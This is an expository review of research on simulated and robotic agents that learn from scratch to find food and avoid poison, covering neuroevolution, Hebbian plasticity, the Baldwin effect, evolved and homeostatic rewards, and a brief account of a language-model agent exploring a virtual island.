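# Learning from simulated survival: agents that start with no human data and must find food and avoid poison

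## What does it mean to learn from survival alone?

Since the 1980s, researchers have built artificial worlds in which simple creatures must find food, avoid poison and keep their energy from running out. Some are simulated and others are small physical robots. Nobody shows them what to do. Each starts with a randomly wired controller, and its behaviour comes from evolution over generations, learning within a lifetime, or both. This work is mainly called artificial life, evolutionary robotics or reinforcement learning. Part of the purpose is to study biology, since simulations let researchers rerun evolution under conditions they control. Researchers also hope that pressures like those that shaped animals could produce machine intelligence without human examples.

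In this literature, an *agent* is a simulated creature or robot that senses its surroundings and chooses actions. Its *policy* is the rule that turns what it senses into what it does. The policy is usually a *neural network*, a set of simple arithmetic units joined by connections. Each connection has a *weight*, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Different weights give different behaviour. An agent that learns *from scratch* starts with random weights, so its behaviour is arbitrary at first.

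### One agent, a few steps

Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, describe a world that is typical in most respects, a grid of cells holding water, energy and biomass. An agent can sense its age, health and stores, the resources in its cell, the compass direction it faces, and the seven-by-seven patch of cells around it. It can rest, turn, step forward, attack, eat or reproduce. Every action uses a little energy and water. If either runs short, the agent's health falls, and at zero health it dies.

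That world has no poison, but many others do. A smaller version with some made-up numbers shows what happens. Resting uses 1 unit of energy, eating uses 2 and moving uses 4, the same proportions as in *Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior*, a simulation of grass-eating agents. A green item adds 15 units and a red one removes 10.

Two agents, A and B, each have 20 units and use 4 with every step. Both step onto a cell with a red item, which leaves them with 16. In A's network, the connection from the "red here" input to the "eat" output has a positive weight, so A eats the item. Eating uses 2 units and the poison removes another 10, leaving A with 4. A uses those on its next step and dies. B's network is identical except that this weight is negative, so B moves on without eating. That step leaves B with 12 units, but it happens to land on a green item, and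 eating it brings B to 25.

B had no idea that red meant poison. It got through because of one number that it happened to have from the start.

Energy in this example is a *homeostatic variable*, an internal quantity that must stay within bounds for the agent to survive. Real policies also involve some chance. Write $x$ for the sensor readings and $\theta$ for all the weights together. The network computes a score $s_a(x;\theta)$ for each action $a$, and the agent takes that action with probability

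$$\pi_\theta(a \mid x) = \frac{e^{s_a(x;\theta)/T}}{\sum_b e^{s_b(x;\theta)/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. With a low $T$ the agent nearly always takes the top-scoring action. The networks of Bejjani and colleagues are of this kind. They have roughly 10,000 to 25,000 adjustable numbers each and no memory, so an agent reacts only to what it senses at that moment.

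### How the weights get better

One way is *neuroevolution*, which means changing neural networks by copying, mutation and selection. B lives and has offspring, and A does not. In the world of Bejjani and colleagues a child's weights are its parent's plus a little random noise,

$$\theta_{\text{child}} = \theta_{\text{parent}} + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ 0.03^2)$$

with a separate draw of $\varepsilon$ for every weight. Other simulations use two parents. In *Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior* the genome is a list of 63 connection weights, and a newborn takes each one from either parent at random before small mutations. Most mutations do nothing useful. The few that help spread, because their carriers leave more copies. *Fitness* is the word for this. It can mean the number of copies an agent actually leaves, or a score that a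 designer computes in order to decide which agents to copy.

*Reinforcement learning* works inside a single agent's lifetime. A *reward function* assigns a number to each moment, say +1 for eating green and −1 for eating red, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the expected total,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Under this scheme A would have received −1 on eating the red item, and the algorithm would have made eating red things a bit less probable. A's death matters less here too. In most reinforcement learning experiments it only ends an episode, after which the same network starts again in a fresh world with everything it has learned so far.

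Reinforcement learning gets feedback at every step, while evolution gets very little from each life, essentially the number of offspring. But someone has to supply the reward function for reinforcement learning, which is a large part of why people who want as little human input as possible keep going back to evolution, even though it is slow.

### What people still put in

An agent that learns without human data gets no text, no demonstrations such as recordings of a person playing the game, and no examples already labeled "food" or "poison".

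Agents that learn from survival alone still depend on many human choices, including the design of their bodies. Floreano and Keller, in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (2010), review an experiment with small round robots in a looping maze. The robots had six distance sensors on one side and two on the other. Their wheels turned equally well both ways, and the score took no account of direction, yet the best robots in every population evolved to drive with the six-sensor side in front. They also settled at about half their top speed, because the sensors refreshed only every 300 milliseconds and a faster robot hit walls before it could detect them. Both habits resulted from the hardware people had chosen, though neither was written into the score.

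The designer also chooses the list of actions. An agent in the world of Bejjani and colleagues has a ready-made "eat" action for each resource, so it has to learn when to eat but not what eating is. The designer sets the physics, the rule that green things are nourishing, and the starting conditions, such as the amount of food, and often writes the score as well.

Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008), in *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, acknowledge that sensors, motors, environments and initial conditions all bring in the designer's knowledge. They rank experiments by the score alone, arguing that it contains the most explicit knowledge about how to solve the task. This is reasonable for robots that mostly resemble one another. It misses a good deal in survival worlds, which may have no score but still contain the designer's knowledge in their rules about food.

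### From a written score to bare birth and death

Still, the ranking is a useful place to start. Nelson and colleagues put training with example data at the top because it needs the most prior knowledge, since the robot merely learns to reproduce known answers. Work on learning from scratch excludes this method. Next come scores that reward particular movements. A designer who wants robots to avoid obstacles might give points for turning whenever the front sensors fire. Robots selected this way evolve to turn when their front sensors fire, which may or may not amount to avoiding obstacles. At the bottom are what the survey calls aggregate scores, which measure only the outcome. For a robot that must carry objects to a nest, the score is the number of objects in the nest at the end, however they got there.

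Aggregate scores can prevent evolution from starting. If no robot in the random first generation carries anything to the nest, every robot scores zero and selection cannot favor any of them. Nelson and colleagues call this the bootstrap problem. They suggest starting with a more helpful score, then switching to plain success or failure, with competition between robots, once some robots can do the task, even badly.

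Survival can influence selection even when a designer has written a score. In another experiment that Floreano and Keller review, robots had a simulated battery that lasted 50 cycles of sensing and moving in a 150-cycle trial. A black patch on the floor recharged it. The score rewarded only fast wheels and distance from walls, not recharging, and the patch lay in a corner, where a robot scored very little. But a robot with a flat battery stopped scoring. After 200 generations, the best robots explored widely and returned to the patch when about a tenth of their charge was left.

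Further along the scale, the designer doesn't write the reward either. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), agents gain energy from food and lose it through movement and metabolism, and their chance of giving birth depends on their energy. Each agent also inherits the reward function it learns from, which can mutate. Researchers call this an evolved reward. Worlds like that of Bejjani and colleagues are at the far end of the scale, with no reward or score, only birth, mutation and death.

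Agents that learn from survival alone still face a bootstrap problem, which designers have to solve by making the world generous enough for some random behaviour to succeed. When Bejjani and colleagues started their simulation, the agents on dry land died of thirst, while those in the water multiplied on the rich supplies there. Without some such easy region, there would have been no second generation. Survival can therefore be the only feedback the agents get, but the experiment always depends on the design of the world as well.

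### Where the idea came from

The first machines in this line did not learn. William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built two electromechanical "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, between Easter 1948 and Christmas 1949, according to the Grey Walter Online Archive. *The first biologically inspired robots* (Holland, 2003) recounts that he wanted to test the hypothesis that complex behaviour might depend less on the number of elements in a brain than on how richly they connect. By Walter's count, even two elements allowed seven patterns: neither active, only the first active, only the second active, both active independently, the first driving the second, the second driving the first, and both driving each other in alternation.

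Each tortoise therefore had a "brain" of two valves. A light sensor turned with the steering wheel, so it always faced the direction of travel. The machine headed for lights and backed off from obstacles. Elsie was also meant to go to a hutch with a charger when its batteries ran low. But Holland examined the one surviving film of the pair and concluded that somebody had almost certainly disabled the steering for the shot in which Elsie heads straight for the hutch.

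The Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda posed a purer form of the survival problem. Toda's "Solitary Fungus Eater", which Pfeifer (1994) dates to 1961, is an imaginary robot that mines uranium on a distant planet and runs on a fungus that grows there. It works until the fungus runs out or it has an accident. The robot must collect fungus to keep mining, but each trip for fungus takes time away from mining. Pfeifer later built physical "New Fungus Eaters" to study emotion, having concluded that decades of research on human emotion had produced virtually no consensus.

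The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described a series of still simpler creatures in the 1984 book *Vehicles*. One has two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back. If each sensor speeds up the motor on its own side, the vehicle swerves away from a lamp. If the wires cross, it turns and accelerates towards the lamp. An onlooker might call the first vehicle afraid and the second aggressive. Braitenberg proposed that building such behaviour is far easier than working out its mechanism by watching, and that people who only watch will usually imagine something too complicated.

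Stewart Wilson introduced learning in 1985, when he put an artificial animal, or "animat", into a grid of trees and food, where it learned by trial and error which moves led to a meal. He later proposed a programme for AI as a whole, in which researchers would build complete but very simple animals in simple worlds, then make the worlds harder step by step. The field at the time mostly built separate pieces of human expertise. Holme and Tsvetkova (2025) point out in *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* that most of its approaches did without a body. The word "animat" caught on more widely than the programme did. In *Dynamic Adjustment of the Motivation Degree in an Action Selection Mechanism*, for instance, animats have hunger, thirst and fatigue, but the programmers supplied the behaviours, including eating, drinking and running away. Experiments that evolved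 robot controllers from random beginnings date from the early 1990s, according to Floreano and Keller, some forty years after Alan Turing suggested using mutation and selection to make intelligent machines.

### Language models on an island

In October 2026, Wright (2026) reported on a quite different kind of agent in *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island*. Wright asked what would happen if an AI system could train itself "from the ground up", and described agents that invented games and built temples. In the study behind the story, *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) placed thirteen copies of an agent called Eko on separate copies of a simulated island for thirty hours each. The island held hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Eko ran on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.7 and had no task or reward.

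Eko also did not need to do anything to survive. The published description of the island includes no food, poison or energy store, and an agent that walked off the edge reappeared at its starting point. Eko was given some direction. A file described it as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring, and an automatic message prompted it to continue whenever it stopped. It perceived the island as text that named every object. The model's weights never changed. Eko kept what it learned in written notes, which carried over when its session restarted each hour.

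The thirteen agents did learn on the island, as Cloos and colleagues showed by comparing them with thirteen others that had no notes from it. Given an hour to get as many objects as possible onto the highest point, the experienced agents averaged 10.3 and the newcomers 3.5. Several of the experienced agents had found that a block flies much higher when thrown in mid-jump, which the designers did not know their simulator allowed. When the researchers deleted every mention of that trick from one agent's notes, the time it needed to land a block on the summit rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes.

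Cloos and colleagues argue from such results that Eko was not just replaying its training data. They are clearly right about its knowledge of the island, but Eko also brought ideas from elsewhere. It bowled with the rock, used the ring as a basketball hoop, laid out Orion in cubes, and ran controlled comparisons. Nothing on the island could have taught it about bowling or Orion. The choice of language model also mattered. Over ten hours, agents running on Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high on each of four signs of play as agents running on Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model. Another language model did the scoring, so the exact ratio deserves some caution, but a gap that size between agents on the same island must come largely from the models themselves. Wright mentions Claude's "vast reservoir of semantic knowledge", but then calls Eko "as naive as a newborn" at moving and handling things,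 even though a newborn does not know that a pile of blocks can be climbed.

Other virtual worlds for language models make the human contribution more explicit. In the survival sandbox *ASIWorld* (2026), agents are first instructed to read the game's public guide. In *AgentGarten* (2026), each agent reads a file that states the goal and the available actions, then practises and writes a playbook for later agents. Practice lasted four rounds in four of its worlds. The from-scratch system that *AgentGarten* uses for comparison trained over millions of episodes and received object positions directly, while the language-model agents had only camera images.

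## How do agents learn to eat food and avoid poison?

Agent B, in the earlier example, walked past the red item because of a weight it had from birth. Evolution can spread such a weight through a whole population, but this takes many generations and only works if red things stay poisonous. An agent whose connections change with experience can learn for itself which colour is bad, though it will make a few mistakes along the way. Most food-and-poison experiments compare or combine evolution and learning.

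### Evolution over generations

Nolfi, Elman and Parisi (1994), in *Learning and Evolution in Neural Networks*, evolved agents that looked for food on a small grid. Their procedure is about as simple as neuroevolution gets. Nolfi and Floreano (1999), in *Learning and Evolution*, describe it, and Carse and Oreland, in *A Note on Learning and Evolution in Neural Networks*, rebuilt it with these settings:

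1. Create 100 networks with random weights.
2. Let each network control an agent for a life of 5,000 actions, and count the food it eats.
3. Rank the agents and keep the best 20.
4. Make five copies of each, which brings the population back to 100.
5. In every copy, pick five weights at random and add a random number between −1 and +1 to each.
6. Return to step 2 with the new population.

If the world contains poison, the count in step 2 becomes food minus poison, and the other steps can stay the same. No step identifies which weight made an agent good or bad, so a harmful weight can spread for a while if it is in the same network as some useful ones.

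### Learning within a lifetime

*Plasticity* is change in a network's connections while the agent is alive. The best-known rule goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection grows stronger when the cells at both ends are active together. As a formula,

$$\Delta w = \eta\, x\, y$$

where $x$ is the activity of the sending unit, $y$ that of the receiving unit, $\Delta w$ the change in the weight between them, and $\eta$ a small number that sets the speed of learning.

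This rule alone is no help against poison. Suppose the weight from "red here" to "eat" is 0.2 and $\eta$ is 0.5. The agent eats a red item, so $x$ and $y$ are both 1 and the weight rises to 0.7. The agent is now keener on red than before, whatever the item did to it. One remedy is a third factor, $m$, which is +1 after food and −1 after poison:

$$\Delta w = \eta\, m\, x\, y$$

Now a poisonous red item takes the weight from 0.2 to −0.3, and the agent leaves the next one alone.

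Working versions also need something to stop weights from growing forever. Stanley, Bryant and Miikkulainen (2003), in *Evolving Adaptive Neural Networks with and without Adaptive Synapses*, used the following rule for connections that excite the receiving unit:

$$\Delta w = \eta_1 (W - w)\,x\,y + \eta_2\, W x\,(y - 1)$$

The first term is Hebb's rule, except that it shrinks as $w$ approaches its maximum $W$. The second is negative whenever the sending unit is active and the receiving unit is not fully active, so a connection that has no effect weakens. Evolution sets $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$.

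A genome can leave out the weights entirely. In a 1996 robot experiment that Nolfi and Floreano review, six inherited bits set each connection's sign, role and learning speed, and which of four Hebbian rules it followed. The weights started at small random values in every life. The best robots learned to drive without getting stuck on walls in fewer than ten cycles of sensing and moving.

### When learning beats instinct

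In a hypothetical example, an agent is offered 10 red and 10 green items over its life. A coin toss at birth determines which colour is poison. Food is worth +1 and poison −1.

| Agent | If red is food | If red is poison | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats only red, from birth | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Eats everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tastes the first item, then eats only the good colour | 9 or 10 | 9 or 10 | 9.5 |

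The taster scores 10 points if its first item is food, because it then eats the other nine items of that colour. If the first item is poison, it loses 1 point and then eats all ten items of the other colour, for a score of 9. An inherited colour preference cannot average more than 0, however long evolution runs.

Suppose the coin is biased, so that red is food in a fraction $p$ of lives. The agent that always eats red now averages $10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$, while the taster still averages 9.5 if it is equally likely to meet either colour first. Always eating red is better only when $p$ is above 0.975, which means red is food in more than 39 lives out of 40.

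Learning is rarely this quick. If an agent needs $k$ bad meals before it switches colour, and can go back for the items it passed, its average drops to $10 - k/2$, and instinct does better once $p$ exceeds $1 - k/40$. With $k = 10$, that threshold is 0.75. So learning is better than instinct when the world changes often between lives, a few mistakes are enough to learn from, and each mistake does little harm. Tasting would be a terrible policy if a single poisonous item killed the agent.

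An agent can also combine instinct with tasting by always trying red first and switching if red turns out to be poison. It averages $10p + 9(1-p) = 9 + p$, which beats the pure instinct for every $p$ below 1 and the unbiased taster whenever red is food more than half the time.

### Agents that taste first

Stanley and colleagues ran an experiment close to this example. A simulated robot started in the middle of a field with eight items, either all food or all poison, and had to eat one to find out which. Eating food briefly switched on a pleasure sensor, and eating poison briefly switched on a pain sensor. Each network had eight trials, half of them with poison, and its score was 32 plus the number of food items it ate minus the number of poison items. The maximum was 64, but a robot that checks every field has to eat one item in each of the four poison trials, so 60 was the best score a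 network could reliably reach.

Stanley and colleagues evolved some populations with plastic connections, which changed by the rule above, and others with weights that stayed fixed for life. Both kinds could have recurrent connections, which feed a unit's activity back into the network. The researchers expected plastic connections to help, but all five fixed-weight runs solved the task within 350 generations, while only three of the five plastic runs solved it within 500.

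The fixed-weight robot used a trick to avoid poison. Its unit for turning left had a strong connection to itself, so once active it stayed active. A signal from the pain sensor shut the unit off for a while, and the robot spun to the right until no food was in front of it. It then drove straight into a wall, which kept it away from the poison. Its behaviour changed with experience although its weights did not, because the memory was in the activity of the units. Five runs of each kind are too few to say much about how often plasticity hurts, but they show that an agent can "learn" about poison without it. They also suggest one reason plasticity can slow evolution, which is that every learning rule adds more parameters to evolve.

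Other tasks seem to favour plasticity. Stanley and colleagues cite a 2000 experiment in which Floreano and Urzelai evolved networks to turn on a light and then move to a grey square. Inherited learning rules helped those networks switch quickly from the first task to the second. More recently, *Experiments in Advancing the Evolution of Artificial Animals* (Hahm, 2025) compared networks with and without Hebbian learning, and also tested wheeled, jointed and soft bodies. *A neural net architecture based on principles of neural plasticity and development* (Wood, Sabaj and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that chased two species of prey. In each generation, one species was chosen at random to have more calories. After several thousand generations, most populations caught a few hundred prey per life and strongly preferred the richer species. The genome could not have contained that preference,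 so the agents must have learned it during their lives. Wood and colleagues report no comparison group without plasticity, though Stanley's robot results suggest one would be useful.

In a harder version of the task, what counts as food changes during the agent's life. In *Towards the Neuroevolution of Low-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Pontes-Filho, Olsen and colleagues (2022) used spiking networks, whose units send brief pulses as nerve cells do. The timing of these pulses determines how connections change. Under one of the available learning rules, a connection grows stronger if its pulse arrives just before the receiving unit fires and weaker if it arrives just after. The genome held only the wiring and the learning rules, and the connection weights were random at birth. The agent saw one black or white item at a time, for a second each, and could eat it or avoid it. After every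 four items, the food rule changed, and could make black, white, both or neither edible. The agent lost one health point per time step for a right action and two for a wrong one.

The best agent averaged 88.4% correct choices over ten tests, compared with about 50% for guessing. At the final moment of each item, its choice was correct 95.9% of the time.

Evolution had little to do with these good scores. Networks that did well were already present in the first generation, and accuracy did not improve over the next thousand generations. The best network was also very simple. It was biased towards "avoid", and the penalty signal connected directly to "eat". The agent was penalised for avoiding food as well as for eating poison, and the penalty came while the item was still there. An agent can therefore do well by trying one action and switching if it is penalised, which is nearly a reflex.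 Plasticity may account for some of the improvement within each second, but measuring how much would require a comparison with plasticity turned off. The agent in the colour example has a harder task, because it has to remember a colour after the item is gone.

### Learning without feedback

In all these experiments, the agent receives some signal when it makes a mistake. Peter Todd and Geoffrey Miller removed that signal in a 1991 simulation, summarised in *Evolving Self-Taught Neural Networks* (Le, 2019). Each agent lived in one of two underwater feeding patches and had to decide whether to eat the red and green things that floated by. It received no feedback on whether it had eaten food or poison. Even so, evolution combined with Hebbian learning did better than either alone.

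Hebbian learning can teach an agent which colour to eat if the agent has a second clue, even a fairly unreliable one. Suppose food smells sweet three times out of four and poison one time out of four, and that evolution has given the agent a fixed connection from "sweet" to "eat". In a patch where food is red and poison is green, the agent will eat red things about three times as often as green ones. The plain rule $\Delta w = \eta x y$ then strengthens the connection from "red" to "eat" faster than the one from "green" to "eat". Colour soon outweighs smell, and because colour is perfectly reliable within a patch, the agent makes fewer errors than it would by smell alone. In a patch where food is green, the same genome produces the opposite preference.

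Nolfi, Elman and Parisi trained their agents on a task other than eating, which was to predict where food would appear after each move. Their world contained no poison. The network received the direction and distance of the nearest food and the action the agent was about to take. It output the next action and a prediction of where the food would appear after the current one. The agent could find the right answer by moving and looking. An algorithm called backpropagation then used the prediction error to adjust the weights in the earlier layer that prediction and action shared, but not the final connections that chose the action.

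Agents that learned to predict also got better at finding food during their lives. The average agent in these populations ate more than the average agent in populations without learning, and the difference was statistically significant from generation 25. The best agents in the populations with learning did no better than the best agents in those without it. Evolved agents learned to predict better than the first generation did from the same experience, though they were no better at predicting at birth.

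Why should practice at one task help with another? Nolfi and colleagues proposed that selection favours networks in a lucky region of weight space, where any change that improves prediction tends to improve foraging as well. Inman Harvey, a critic of this account, suggested in 1996 that mutation had knocked good networks slightly off their best weights, and that almost any training would tend to carry them back past those weights. Carse and Oreland tested both ideas on the best networks from 20 runs of each kind. These are the average amounts of food they ate:

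| Networks | Learning switched off | Learning switched on |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved without learning | 674 | 242 |
| Mutated copies of these | 351 | 192 |
| Evolved with learning | 490 | 646 |
| Mutated copies of these | 315 | 406 |

On Harvey's account, learning should help the mutated copies in the second row, but it nearly halves the food they get. Nolfi's account fits the results better, since networks evolved with learning clearly depend on it, but it doesn't explain why the average improved and the best did not. Carse and Oreland found that the two kinds of population were equally good before mutation and differed only afterwards, when mutation had harmed the offspring of learners less.

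Carse and Oreland tentatively attribute the benefit of learning to how the simulation rounded outputs. It turned each action output into a 0 or a 1 at a threshold of 0.5, so a small change from 0.51 to 0.49 could swap a left turn for a right turn. Learning constantly changes the weights slightly, so a network with outputs close to the threshold will make mistakes during its lifetime and leave fewer copies. The remaining networks are ones that small changes, including mutations, don't disrupt. Consistent with this, the outputs of networks evolved with learning stayed further from the threshold. If they are right, learning helped here by making agents robust, and it might help much less in a simulation with smooth actions.

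### Agents that teach themselves

Nam Le's agents produce their own teaching signal. Each agent has two networks that receive the same inputs. The action network moves the agent, and the teaching network outputs what the action network should have done. At every step, backpropagation brings the action network's output slightly closer to the teaching network's. The teaching network stays fixed during the agent's life. Evolution shapes it and the action network's starting weights. Nolfi and Parisi had used a similar design in the 1990s, and Robinson and Bullinaria, in *Neuroevolution of Auto-Teaching Architectures*, applied the idea to foraging that has to change with the season. The next section covers a related approach, in which agents inherit an evolved reward function.

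*Evolving Self-Supervised Neural Networks* (Le, 2019) studies the version with poison. Twenty agents shared a square world, 640 units wide, with 60 pieces of food and poison. An agent ate any piece it touched, gaining 1 energy from food and losing 1 from poison. Agents could see only within 40 units, and they received colour as four bits. Food and poison codes could share some bits, as with 1110 for one kind of food and 0111 for one kind of poison. After 5,000 steps the agents had offspring, which inherited each weight from the first parent with probability $f_1/(f_1+f_2)$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the parents' scores. Le tested evolution alone, self-teaching alone and both together on four maps, running each 30 times for 100 generations.

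Combining evolution with self-teaching worked best on every map. On the easiest map, where every agent started out facing the food, the average agent gathered about 40 more units of energy with both than with evolution alone. On the two hardest maps, agents without self-teaching ate nothing. Agents that taught themselves from random weights in each generation averaged close to zero energy on every map, so as a group they had not learned to tell food from poison.

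The zero scores on the hard maps reflect how the agents moved more than how they handled poison. When an agent sees nothing, all its inputs are 0, so a network with fixed weights gives the same output at every step. The agent goes straight ahead forever, stands still, or turns 20 degrees each time and circles in a space about six units across. On those maps the straight line passed between the food and the poison. No agent ate, so all the scores were equal and selection could not favor any of them, which is the bootstrap problem again. Mutation could not fix this quickly, because it was rare and never changed a weight by more than 0.05, while the starting weights had a standard deviation of 1. Self-teaching changes the weights even when an agent sees nothing, so the agent's path eventually bends, and some agents bump into food. Le gives much the same explanation for the food-only version,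 where agents that relied on evolution alone also ate nothing on the harder map. A little random turning might have had the same effect as self-teaching, but none of Le's three conditions tests that.

Le's agents also could not solve the colour example. Their teaching network receives colours and positions but not energy, so a bad meal doesn't change what it teaches, which comes only from evolution. That was enough in Le's world because the code for poison never changed. If a coin toss at each birth had decided which code meant poison, these agents would have averaged about zero in the long run, like the agent that always eats red.

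### Does learning turn into instinct?

In all these simulations, offspring inherit copies of the weights or rules their parent had at birth, not what it learned during its life. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin and others proposed that learning can still steer evolution, an idea now known as the Baldwin effect. *Evolution, Learning, and Instinct* describes two steps. First, learning helps evolution find good solutions, because individuals that are nearly right can learn the rest and survive. In the second step, called genetic assimilation, mutations gradually make instinctive what earlier generations had to learn.

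The classic demonstration is *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987), in which a network has 20 possible connections and only one exact combination has any value. Without learning, a random genome has a 1 in $2^{20}$ (about one in a million) chance of being right, and a nearly correct genome gains nothing. Hinton and Nowlan then allowed each gene to be 1, 0 or "?", where a question mark means that the individual tries out settings at random during its life. An agent with ten correct genes and ten question marks needs about $2^{10}$, or 1,024, guesses. An agent with eleven correct genes and nine question marks needs half as many, so it has more of its life left to benefit. Selection can therefore favor genomes with more correct genes, and correct fixed genes replace question marks, though some question marks persist.

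Le concludes that the food-only results show a "Baldwin-like Effect". The results fit the first step of the Baldwin effect, since evolution and self-teaching together did better than either alone. The foragers of Nolfi, Elman and Parisi fit that step less well, if learning only protected them from mutation. Learning can also hinder evolution. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) found that learning kept a population alive where evolution alone led to extinction, but also hid badly adapted agents from selection.

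Testing for the second step requires switching learning off in evolved agents and checking whether they can already do what their ancestors learned. Le did not run this test, but when Carse and Oreland did, their learners dropped from 646 to 490, well short of the 674 reached by networks that evolved without learning. So a good deal of the skill was present at birth, but each agent still had to learn part of it. Nolfi and Floreano agree that assimilation in these foragers was incomplete. They attribute this to backpropagation adjusting many weights in a coordinated way, whereas mutation changes a few at random, so a short stretch of learning may correspond to an impossibly long list of mutations. Hinton and Nowlan's model does not have this obstacle, because learning and mutation flip the same switches. Downing, who reviewed this research, also considers the second step hard to reconcile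 with neural networks.

Assimilation also requires that learning put an agent at a disadvantage. In the colour example with $p = 1$, where red is always food, an agent that tastes red first and is ready to switch scores 10, the same as one that eats red by instinct, so selection favours neither. If a fair coin decides whether red is food, there is no colour preference to assimilate, though evolution can still build in the habit of tasting and the aversion to whatever causes pain.

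Nolfi and Parisi saw something similar in 1997 with self-teaching robots that had to explore an arena rather than find food. The arena's walls were dark in some lives and bright in others, which changed how far away the robots' sensors could detect them. At birth these robots explored worse than robots that had evolved without learning, but by the end of their lives they explored better. From the start, they also moved in ways that made their sensor readings differ more between the two arenas, which gave their teaching networks more information to use.

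## Where do an agent's wants come from?

Le's self-teaching agents could not learn from a bad meal. To do so, an agent needs something that marks some outcomes as good and others as bad. In most reinforcement learning, a person writes the rule for this, but it can also come from evolution or from the state of the agent's body. An agent's "wants" here are the outcomes that its learning pushes it towards. A later section discusses whether that makes them goals of its own.

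### An inherited judge

The best-known early version is a 1991 simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman. Their agents lived on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores, trees to hide in and walls. Each agent had two networks that received the same sensor readings. The action network chose a move, and the evaluation network produced a single number, $E$, for how good the current situation was. Agents inherited the evaluation network and kept it unchanged for life. They also inherited starting weights for the action network, which then learned from the change in evaluation:

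$$r_t = E_t - E_{t-1}$$

If the number went up, the last move became more probable in similar situations. If it went down, the move became less probable.

Ackley and Littman left out many settings and reported no statistics, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world and ran it thousands of times. In their version, an agent's "plant to the north" sensor reads 1 when the plant is in the next cell and falls steadily to 0.5 at four cells, the limit of sight. A step north from three cells away to two raises the reading from 0.67 to 0.83. If the evaluation network has a weight of +1 from that sensor, the agent learns to approach plants. With a weight of −1, the same step would count as a mistake, and the agent would learn to walk away from its food. The agent can't correct the weight during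 its life, so it would probably starve without passing the weight on.

An evaluation network that rewards approaching plants also needs a positive weight on the agent's own energy. Otherwise, the evaluation drops when the agent eats a plant, because the plant disappears. Even in this small world, the network therefore needs several compatible weights.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran 4,000 trials of each kind, and stopped a trial when every agent was dead or after 2,000 steps. Populations with both evolution and learning lasted 1,075 steps on average. Those that learned but inherited nothing lasted 1,015, random walkers 864, and populations with evolution but no learning 837. Adding inheritance to learning gained only about 60 steps, while replacing the neural networks with short lists of soft if-then rules gained about 200. The 60-step gain is rather weak evidence for the value of inherited wants,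 though 2,000 steps is very little time for evolution. A successful individual in the original simulation lived for 25,000 steps, according to *Out of Control*, which describes a video of these creatures that Ackley showed at a 1990 conference.

### Why not simply reward fitness?

An agent rewarded only when its offspring were born might take thousands of steps before each reward, and the reward would not indicate which of those steps had helped.

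Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, keep fitness, $F$, which scores a whole life, separate from the reward function, $r$, which guides learning along the way. For a given agent and a range of worlds it might be born into, the best reward function is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness:

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}_{W}\big[F(h_{r,W})\big]$$

Here $h_{r,W}$ is the life the agent lives when it learns from $r$ in world $W$. The definition does not require $r^*$ to resemble $F$.

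The first test world is a six-by-six grid divided into four rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating stops hunger for a single step. A thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink it becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step. Fitness is the number of steps in the agent's 75,000-step life when it is not hungry. Thirst does not directly affect fitness.

Singh and colleagues then tried 3,240 reward functions based on hunger and thirst. This was the best one:

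| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the first row matters most, and in that row thirst lowers the reward by an extra 0.04. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst in this way. The penalty could not be too large, because agents with a much stronger dislike of thirst were hardly ever thirsty but ate too little.

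In principle the agents did not need the penalty, because they could sense their thirst and would eventually have learned from food rewards alone to drink before eating. But they had only 75,000 steps, and with the penalty a drink increases their reward immediately instead of several moves later. A better learner should therefore need less of a gap between reward and fitness. Singh and colleagues found $r^*$ by trying every candidate, so their experiment shows which reward is best but not that evolution would find it.

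### Rewards for staying in balance

The thirst penalty is the same however long the agent has gone without water. In animals the value of a reward varies with need, and a food pellet is worth more to a hungry rat than to a full one. The neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a reward with this property. Let $h_i$ be the current level of a homeostatic variable such as energy or water, and $h_i^*$ its set point, the level the body does best at. The agent's drive, $D$, is its distance from all its set points together, and reward is the reduction in that distance:

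$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m} \qquad r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

The exponents $n$ and $m$ control how steeply the drive grows with distance from the set point. If energy is the only variable, with a set point of 50, $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, the drive is the square of the distance from 50. For an agent at 20, a meal worth 10 units reduces the drive from 900 to 400, a reward of 500. At 40 the same meal brings a reward of 100, and at 50 it brings −100 because the agent has overeaten. A poisonous item that removes 10 units at 40 brings −300. This agent can learn to avoid poison without an inherited dislike of it, as long as the energy loss follows soon enough for the agent to connect the two.

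Adding up the discounted rewards over a life gives

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t = D(H_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^{t-1} D(H_t)$$

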